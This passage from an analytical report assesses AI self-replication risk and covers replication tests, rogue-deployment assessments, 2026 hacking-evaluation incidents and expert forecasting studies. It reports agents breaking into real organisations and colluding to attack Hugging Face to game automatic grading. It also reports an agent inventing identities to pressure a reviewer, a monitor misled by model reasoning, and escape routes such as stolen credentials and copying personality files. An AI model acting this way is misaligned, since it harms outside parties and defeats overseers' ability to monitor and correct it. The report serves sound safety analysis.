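Anthropic states many of the same limits. It calls the success rate with unlocked network ports an "upper bound on real-world success". It also says it has not demonstrated replication through commercial data centres, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that the company has not shown a fully autonomous rogue system spreading across real household devices.

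Cheap hardware is a further constraint. The researchers, rather than an AI, split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes, and the minimum of 30 million tokens that models needed for The Last Ones would take nearly two and a half years. The comparison is rough because the total may include text that the model reads, which takes less time than writing, but 15 TV boxes are clearly too slow for an attack of that kind.

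The objections weaken the evidence from these successes but don't eliminate it. A planted weakness makes the break-in easier but doesn't help the model get a copy running afterwards. Some real targets are also easy to break into, and Anthropic has disclosed four security incidents in which Claude affected outside parties during cyber evaluations.

### The projection for small models

Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. By the end of October 2026, nobody had reported a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completing that sequence. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027, but said Anthropic's staff may know things about current research that he doesn't.

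Whether small models can already replicate from end to end depends on the test. In Palisade's study, Qwen3.6-27B, which is below Anthropic's limit of 30 billion parameters, broke into a machine and started a copy of itself in a third of its attempts. Five months later, Zhou and Freeman reported that small models couldn't complete the chain. The two findings are compatible because Palisade's model ran on a data-centre chip, whereas Anthropic was interested in spread across cheap and unfamiliar hardware. Someone who says that only end-to-end success matters still has to choose where the sequence begins and ends, and under what conditions it is tested. These choices can decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

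If the projection comes true, it would remove most of O'Reilly's objection about size, since a model that could complete the sequence would then be small enough to transfer. His objection about soft targets would remain, because the test involves an easy break-in.

### What a failed step rules out

Component tests are better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. AISI claims that a model that can't do all the tasks in RepliBench probably can't replicate, given AISI's account of what replication requires. This claim is supported by the fact that a model can't complete a sequence of steps more often than it succeeds at the weakest one. In 2025, the tested models failed completely at the identity check that a financial service would require, so they couldn't carry out any plan that depended on passing one, however good they were at everything else. AISI therefore concluded that these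 models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the components.

The inference fails if the model can reach the same result without the failed step. A system that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need to pay for any, so it may never face an identity check. Anthropic's researchers mention several other routes, including breaching data centres quickly, tricking people into providing computing credits, and using stolen account details to run on a commercial AI service at somebody else's expense.

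*Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes how an agent could replicate without copying model weights. Agents built with software such as OpenClaw get their character and instructions from small text files, around 50 kilobytes in total, and run on an existing model. Copying such an agent means copying only those files, which are about two million times smaller than O'Reilly's 100 gigabytes, so the noise he describes would largely disappear. The agent would still need access to a model, and if that came from a commercial service, the provider could cut it off.

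Several unlikely routes can add up to a noticeable risk. If a model has a 5% chance of success by each of three routes, its chance of succeeding by at least one is 14% if the routes are independent, and between 5% and 15% otherwise. Anyone arguing from inability therefore has to find a step the model would fail for each route that people can think of, and could still be wrong because of a route nobody has thought of.

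Some routes to loss of control don't involve spreading across the internet. METR's report of May 2026 considered whether AI systems could run "rogue deployments" inside the companies that build them, pursuing their own aims on the company's computers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments. METR's researcher inside Anthropic found weaknesses that a model could exploit, but also that leading models were "comically bad" at some parts of the process. A system already running on its developer's machines doesn't need to obtain weights or rent a server, but it must stay unnoticed. Low stealth scores are therefore more reassuring about this route than low replication scores, and a developer that watched only for end-to-end replication could miss it.

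### How late a whole-sequence test sounds the alarm

Component scores are useful for forecasting because of the same arithmetic that makes them look uninformative. Suppose a sequence has ten independent steps of equal difficulty, and ability rises by one unit on the Rasch scale with each generation.

| Generation | Success on each step | Whole sequence | Chance of no success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
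| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 94% |
| 2 | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 3 | 92% | 42% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 97% | 72% | Almost nil |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | Almost nil |

An analyst who ran only the whole sequence would probably see no successes in the first generation, might see none in the second, and would see four out of ten in the third. An analyst who also tracked each step would see the success rate per step rise from 60% to 80% over the first two generations, and could infer that another such gain would make success on the whole sequence common. The example assumes independent steps and no retries, so a real forecast would be rougher, and retries would make the jump come earlier.

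Palisade's results can be read in the same way. If its task consisted of three equally hard, independent steps (breaking in, getting the login details and starting the copy), the rise from 5% to 81% overall would mean a rise from 37% to 93% on each step. Models would then have been completing each step more than a third of the time a year before they usually succeeded at the whole task.

Defenders of the threshold view can fairly object that forecasts from component scores can easily be wrong by years, because nobody knows how many steps a real attempt would need, how hard the untested ones are or how they depend on each other. An analyst who raises the alarm at 60% may have to explain for a long time why nothing has happened. This uncertainty is a reason to put wide margins on the forecast, but it doesn't justify waiting for a whole-sequence success, because the time between that success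 and widespread access to the same ability can be short.

Cyber ability gives one measurement of that time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from end to end by itself, and gave only selected defenders access to it. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also strong at building such exploits. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, but five months is within AISI's independent estimate of the lag, four to seven months. A government that started preparing only after a whole-sequence success would have had less than half a year.

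### What a complete run is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a model can replicate in the real world. She can test it on separate components, on the whole sequence in an undefended network, or on the whole sequence in a realistic network whose defenders respond to alarms. The pass rates below are invented.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Her 5% after a pass | Her 5% after a failure |
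|---|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 95% | 40% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Whole sequence, undefended | 95% | 15% | 25% | 0.3% |
| Whole sequence, realistic defences | 60% | 1% | 76% | 2.1% |

In both columns, the undefended sequence is a better test than the components, because it includes joining the steps together and because a model that could replicate in the real world should find it easy. To that extent, the preference for end-to-end tests is justified. But a pass raises her estimate only to 25%, and the published replication tests resemble this row much more than the row below, where the model faces realistic defences. A success there would be much more worrying, but she would learn less from a failure, since even a capable model might set off an alarm.

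Component scores show how much a failing model still has to improve, which results for the whole sequence cannot. One model might succeed at each of ten steps 60% of the time, and another at nine steps 99% of the time and at the tenth only 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the models complete the sequence in 0.6% and 0.9% of attempts, so both will probably score zero in ten runs. The first model has to improve at every step, while the second needs only one better tool, or one person willing to help with the tenth step, to raise its chance of success to about 90%. AISI's description of the models it tested in 2025 fits the second case better, since it found that a few key tasks were holding them back.

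## What did the incidents of 2026 add to the test scores?

The incidents of 2026 showed more about what models are inclined to do, and how poorly people were containing them, than about what models can do. Between January and July, AI agents taking hacking tests broke into, or tried to break into, the systems of real organisations outside the tests. Nobody planned these events as measurements, but they show whole courses of action against real targets, which the published end-to-end tests don't.

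### METR's assessment in May

Two months before the best-known incident, METR had assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study. METR judged it plausible that these models could have started a small rogue deployment inside their companies, and that they had a motive to. They couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

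METR based its conclusion about motive mostly on incidents, because it put little weight on propensity benchmarks. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have completed it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR thought routine monitoring could catch all of them if companies applied it.

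### What three organisations disclosed

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. Each agent was meant to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been stuck on tasks that, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. They had found a way to produce the answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the automatic marking would check how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked.

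The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Their remit didn't include assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of the runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

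In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. One model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. Other runs ended because the session timed out or the model used up its token budget, and Anthropic learned of every incident only afterwards.

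AISI caught its own incident sooner. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI contained it on 28 July, within about an hour of discovering it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers one hacking evaluation, run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

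### Why the rates can't be compared

The obvious calculation divides incidents by runs:

Anthropic: 3 / 141,006 ≈ 2.1 per 100,000

AISI: 10 / 122 ≈ 8.2 per 100

AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, but the two organisations counted different things. Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs, and counting those runs instead gives a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, which halves the gap. Anthropic also counted only cases in which a model got into somebody's systems, while AISI counted attempts, the most serious of which failed.

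Access differed even more. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic's connection was accidental, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. A model could have got online in all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs, but in many it may have had no reason to try. The relevant denominator would be the number of runs in which a model was stuck on its task and had an open connection. If there were only 73 such runs, six break-ins would give the same 8.2% rate as AISI's. Nobody has published the true number. BTW Media also warns that 141,006 is the scope of a review, not the base for a universal failure rate.

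The incident rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's wider search brought the total to seven runs in 481 million, or about 1.5 per 100 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate per run, even though Anthropic had found one more incident. The rate fell because the wider search included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking.

The safeguards also differed. Anthropic was relying on isolation from the internet, which failed, while AISI had chosen not to isolate the models and relied on general security monitoring. In both sets of incidents, the models ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking requests, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary use.

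AISI's average of 8% also combines models with very different rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, both in one of its 35 runs, a rate of 3%. The other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were therefore from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, a rate of 21%. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

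These percentages are calculated as if the runs were independent, but one of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The problem is worse at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents joined an attack that others had started, so the 700 participants are closer to one observation than to 700. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures.

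### Ability, propensity and safeguards

The incidents bear on all three factors in the formula for harm, but not equally.

| Event | Ability | Propensity | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Getting out of isolation; cooperation among hundreds of agents | Attacked an outside company to cheat on a test | Isolation between agents and from the internet failed |
| Break-ins found by Anthropic | Mostly basic techniques | Some models continued despite signs that the targets were real | An open connection went unnoticed; normal classifiers were off |
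| AISI's July tests | Long deceptive efforts, which failed | Deceived real people without being told to | Human reviewers stopped the worst attempts; monitoring came late |

Anthropic's cases add little evidence about ability. Claude exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords, and earlier cyber scores had already shown that it could do this. The Hugging Face attack adds more, because the agents got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. They also reached milestones together that none of them could have reached alone. RepliBench and Google DeepMind's stealth challenges test agents one at a time, so neither could have measured this. Claude never copied itself out of its test environment in the first three incidents, and AISI's agents didn't try to break out of theirs, so these cases provide almost no evidence about self-replication.

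The evidence on propensity is stronger, and Anthropic changed its interpretation of it. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, arguing that Claude had been told there was no internet and had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing the systems were simulated. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the Mythos 5 incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

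The researchers also edited the transcript to make the setting look more real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more often that it might be on the real internet, but it continued about as often as before. It gave up the original attack only when a message stated outright that the target was a live machine. So a false belief can't fully explain the behavior, at least for this model.

The incidents mainly show that some models will do serious harm to complete a task, which falls short of showing that a model would try to escape human control. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. AISI can't yet say when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An analyst should therefore raise her estimate of the middle factor, but by less than if a model had tried to free itself.

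The propensity to cause harm doesn't seem to follow a smooth slope either. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking task and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful. The rate was 22% for Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5, then 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic believes it contributed to the peak by leaving some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training. A forecast based on rising ability would have missed both the peak and the fall. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the test is designed to provoke misbehaviour and the models were right when they concluded that they were in a simulation.

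Anthropic found that the classifiers on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor designed to catch sabotage would probably have missed Mythos 5, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The figure rose to about 50% when researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In May, METR had thought that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the most advanced models need to reason in words to do hard tasks. Anthropic's result is a reason to be less confident in that, because a model can mislead a monitor unintentionally.

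The incidents can raise a risk estimate a lot even if the estimate of ability hardly changes. Suppose an analyst had put the three factors at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, which multiply to a risk of one in a thousand. If the incidents lead her to raise them to 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk becomes five in a thousand. The change in ability multiplies the risk by 1.25, and the other two changes together multiply it by four.

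### Had earlier scores pointed to these events?

Before July, Mythos Preview had already completed a simulated takeover of a company network, so nobody following the cyber scores should have been surprised that a later model could get into a poorly protected real network.

The low stealth scores also fit most of what happened. The agents at OpenAI left behind tens of thousands of messages, and AISI's agent set off the alarm by sending data through an anonymity network. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents at OpenAI only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their attempts to disguise their actions were meant to fool the automatic marking. They did fake small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which goes beyond anything in METR's earlier catalogue, but the fakes that investigators saw were easy to notice.

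Poor stealth didn't prevent the incidents, though, and a low stealth score is reassuring only where someone is monitoring the model. Claude made no attempt to conceal what it was doing, and one break-in still went unnoticed from January to August.

Tests of propensity gave much less warning. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour, but its audits before release didn't reveal anything this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. AISI says it didn't anticipate how severe its agents' actions would be. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, recalls expecting that a few agents had broken out separately. She was surprised to find that over a thousand had cooperated, and that some had risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

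One reading, which AISI's own account supports, is that models crossed a threshold and nobody noticed. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The arrangement stopped being safe at some point, but no threshold on any test marked that point.

The other interpretation is that badly configured tests exposed abilities that people already knew about. All three organisations had given some agents tasks that were impossible, or that looked impossible because of a mistake. In Anthropic's January case, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as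 intended.

The second reading better explains the role of ability in Anthropic's cases. It works less well for Hugging Face, where the agents got through a barrier instead of finding it open. It also leaves some of AISI's runs unexplained, because the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the task. The two readings are compatible if ability rose smoothly while the safeguards stayed the same. The threshold would then be the point at which the models became able to get past the safeguards, and an analyst looking only at the models' scores would see nothing unusual there.

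If configuration was the main cause, incidents should become rare once evaluators fix their test environments. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In a blog post of 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, also carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. That suggests the tendency isn't confined to the models involved in July, but not that such attacks would get past better safeguards. Three days later, AISI described changes to its own evaluation security, so it has barely begun to be possible to compare incidents before and after such fixes, which would show whether configuration was the main cause.

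### Incidents are found by those who look

The sudden jump in disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 partly reflects when people began to look for them. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic started searching two days later and had found three more by the next day, but the earliest of those dated back to April, and a fourth dated back to January. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

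The victims can't be relied on to report incidents either. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its first three incidents hadn't noticed the intrusions.

A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that no incident happened, unless somebody has searched. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has had such an incident. If the laboratory searches its records with a method that finds 75% of incidents, and finds nothing, her estimate falls to about 6%. If it doesn't search, and only 10% of incidents would come to light without a search, hearing nothing lowers her estimate only to 18%. The 75% matches Anthropic's first search, which found three of the four incidents now known, but it may be too high because nobody can count the incidents that both searches missed.

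METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is the best public example of a search that found nothing. It should count for more than silence from a company that hasn't looked, but less than a completed review.

Selection also distorts comparisons between companies. Of the 24 incidents that METR's catalogue takes from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more detail, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

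Outsiders rarely have the access they would need to get better denominators for incident rates. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred there. Simulations of the incidents, like Anthropic's and AISI's, have a known number of runs and test every model under similar conditions. But a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently than it would if it were really online.

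## How far do experts say such results would move them?

In 2023, forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk typically said a finding of self-replication would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold, but only to 1%. Forecasters who were worried about the risk typically said it would hardly change theirs. These answers are the best direct evidence on how experts expect to react to such results, though people don't always change their minds as they predict.

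### The study and its central question

In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 0.38%. Discussion among the participants did little to narrow the gap.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up meant to find out why. In April and May 2023, the organisers brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The organisers had picked the participants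 because they disagreed, so their estimates don't represent experts in general.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

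Extinction is a much narrower outcome than loss of control, since a system could permanently escape its operators without killing everybody. The two groups were closer on a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included a halving of the population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave this wider set a 30% chance and the concerned group gave it 40%. A sceptic who would barely raise their estimate of extinction might still raise their estimate of loss of control a good deal.

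The participants also forecast possible findings by 2030. The finding closest to the tests of replication and stealth was a conclusion by METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project that leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". Participants estimated the chance of each finding and the risk if it occurred, and the researchers calculated the risk if it did not. The figures below are group medians.

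| Finding by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
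| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.00% / 0.02% |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not be consistent with each other. For example, someone who thinks both answers are possible can't consistently start at 25%, stay there after a "yes" and fall to 22.8% after a "no". Their starting estimate should be an average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely they think each answer is.

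Steady growth in general ability would do little to resolve the disagreement between the groups, as the coding row shows. Both groups thought the coding result likely, and the median sceptic's estimate was the same whether or not it happened. Both also gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at the mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed much more about what such systems would do and whether people would stop them.

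### Measuring how informative a finding is

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve their forecast of the catastrophe. If p is the estimate of the risk before the answer and q is the estimate after it, the gain from one answer is

D = q × log₁₀(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₁₀((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The value of information is the average of the two possible gains, weighted by their chances:

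value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

The logarithms give more weight to changes near zero, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

The participants' names are invented. For the replication question, Riley and Flint were in the middle of their groups on this measure. The likelihood ratios in the last row follow from their forecasts.

| | Riley (concerned) | Flint (sceptic) |
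|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 55% | 1% |
| Risk before the answer | 30% | 1.10% |
| Risk if yes | 35% | 1.30% |
| Risk if no | 23.9% | 1.10% |
| Value of information | 0.0032 | 0.00000076 |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 1.26 | 1.18 |

For Riley, D is about 0.0025 after a yes and 0.0040 after a no. Weighting these by the 55% chance of a yes and the 45% chance of a no gives 0.0032. For Flint, D is about 0.000075 after a yes, but the chance of a yes is only 1%, and a no changes almost nothing.

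The question's value of information is about 4,200 times as high for Riley as for Flint, yet a positive finding would multiply their odds by nearly the same amount. Most of the difference in value comes from how likely each thought the finding was and how high their risk estimates already were. Value of information is therefore useful for choosing which test to run, but it is a poor guide to how far people should revise their estimates once the result is in. The likelihood ratio is a better measure of that, and it is small for both Riley and Flint.

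A forecaster who is nearly certain has little left to learn, so the study also divides each value by the most that any question could provide. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 0.27 to Riley, so the replication question provides 1.2% of the maximum. The median share for this question was 1.35% among the concerned participants and 0.90% among the sceptics. Even each participant's most informative question typically provided only 5 to 10% of the maximum.

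### How much disagreement it would settle

The replication question was still the best one the study found for reducing disagreement between the groups. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, some version of it was expected to reduce disagreement the most. The next-best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

The reduction was small, about 5% for the median pair. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.20%, and Yael, from the concerned group, started at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators reported the finding, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap would grow to about 30 points. If evaluators did not report it by the end of 2030, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

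To average the two outcomes, the researchers combined Blake's 15% chance of the finding with Yael's 31.5% into a joint 22%. Averaging the gaps with that weight gives 21.7 points, but the study reports 21.48 because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. On either figure, the pair would expect to end up about one point closer, and only because the alarming finding, which would push them further apart, would probably not occur.

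Partial results can have the same effect. Suppose the tests of 2026 persuaded both Blake and Yael that the chance of the finding by 2030 was 70%, and changed none of their other views. Yael's estimate of the risk would rise to about 27% and Blake's to 0.21%, so they would disagree more about the risk even though they agreed completely about the tests.

More informative questions may exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers should change people's estimates. Eight superforecasters then made the forecasts used to score them. The questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Careful design therefore helps, although eight forecasters is a small group.

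### Has the finding occurred?

Probably not yet. The study's terms require an evaluator to establish all three abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them.

The evidence is clearest for the ability to devise strategies for replication. This requires detailed, executable plans, and the models in Palisade Research's tests went further by starting working copies. The evidence is less clear for the ability to acquire resources. Models took over computers in both Palisade's and Anthropic's tests, but a strict judge would say the targets were too easy to closely simulate the real world.

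The evidence is weakest for the ability to avoid deactivation. In May, METR judged that a rogue deployment couldn't survive a serious effort to shut it down, and in July, AISI contained its agents soon after discovering what they were doing.

The wording leaves some room for interpretation. On a lenient reading, a system avoids deactivation if it runs so many copies that switching one off makes no difference. On a strict reading, it has to break into secured data centres and resist removal, since the largest models need specialised hardware. If evaluators disagreed, a panel would try to determine what most of them believed, so the answer could depend partly on who sat on the panel.

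### Predicted and actual changes of mind

The participants' forecasts of their own reactions were unstable. When they first answered a version of the replication question in about ten minutes, the sceptics' median estimate after the finding was 0.25%. When they spent about an hour on a slightly reworded version, it was 1%. The concerned group's median chance that the finding would occur fell from 40% to 25%. Not everyone answered every quick question, so some of the difference may come from who replied.

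Concerned participants also considered two escalating disasters caused by AI. After ten minutes' thought, the median participant said the disasters would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, presumably because some people expected a disaster to provoke an effective response and others saw it as a sign of worse to come.

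Real events also moved people in ways they hadn't predicted. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would change their estimates little. But of the six who lowered their estimates during the project, three cited the growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Partly for this reason, one of them went from 60% to 30%, dividing the odds by 3.5. By comparison, the replication finding would have multiplied the odds by less than 1.5 for Riley, Flint, Blake and Yael.

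It is unknown whether the participants have changed their estimates since. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) returned to the limits of this kind of collaboration, but it too came out before the replication tests of 2026. Public reactions to those tests are a weak substitute, because most consist of reasons rather than probabilities. For example, we can't tell from Jamieson O'Reilly's objections to Palisade's study whether it changed his estimate of the risk. Ajeya Cotra's surprise at the Hugging Face attack suggests that she changed her mind about something, but not by how much.

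The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that experts as a group are divided, but it doesn't follow the same people over time, so its findings can't be used to tell whether individuals have changed their views.

### Why the same result moves people differently

Starting estimates account for much of the difference in percentage points. Riley's estimate would rise by five points and Flint's by 0.2, although their likelihood ratios are almost the same. Someone who looked only at the points might think Flint had ignored the evidence.

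The more an expert expects a result, the less it can raise their estimate. Riley started at 30% and gave the finding a 55% chance, so it could raise Riley's estimate to at most about 55% (30 divided by 0.55), because expected changes must average out to zero. Flint gave the finding a 1% chance, so it could in principle have raised Flint's estimate from 1.1% almost to certainty. It barely moved because Flint saw little connection between a model's ability to replicate and the end of humanity.

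Other sceptics explained why that connection might be weak. One of them, James, pointed out that a model might have the three abilities only barely, and that showing them in a test doesn't mean there is a dangerous system outside the test. The finding also didn't require a model to harm anyone or to be able to improve itself. In terms of the formula for harm, James accepted that the finding would raise the chance that a model is able to escape, but not the chance that it would try. He thought the safeguards might improve, because people would probably respond by strengthening them.

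James was the only sceptic who thought these abilities unlikely to be very dangerous, but many of the other sceptics doubted that an AI would want to harm people. They argued that harmful goals are a small share of all the goals a system might have, and that deception and violence have serious drawbacks. The concerned participants replied that resources and survival help with almost any goal, so a system wouldn't need to hate people to take what they depend on. Someone who believes this will worry much more about an AI's ability to gain resources and resist shutdown.

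Members of the concerned group disagreed about whether discovering such abilities would be good or bad news, because they held different beliefs about safeguards. One participant would have raised their estimate by 10 percentage points because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Two others would have become less worried, because evaluators good enough to discover such abilities by 2030 might also help to contain them. Another thought that a better policy response and a shorter time to prepare might cancel each other out.

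People may also have been imagining different events. A participant who expects AI to be safe might picture a model that only technically meets the terms, while a worried one might picture a system resisting a powerful government. Their answers would then differ even if they would react the same way to the same event. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes a related criticism of the study's method, arguing that a shared list of conditional questions can miss how differently people who disagree often see the world. A detailed account of a real test would remove some of this ambiguity, though readers could still disagree about whether the model would succeed against a defended target.

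*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, concluded that people differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, rather than in their moral values. Evidence could therefore help resolve such disagreements, but the sceptics and the concerned group also differed over what counts as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted real demonstrations. The concerned group gave theoretical arguments more weight and doubted that past technologies were a good guide to AI.

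The two groups also trusted different people. If three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their own estimates.
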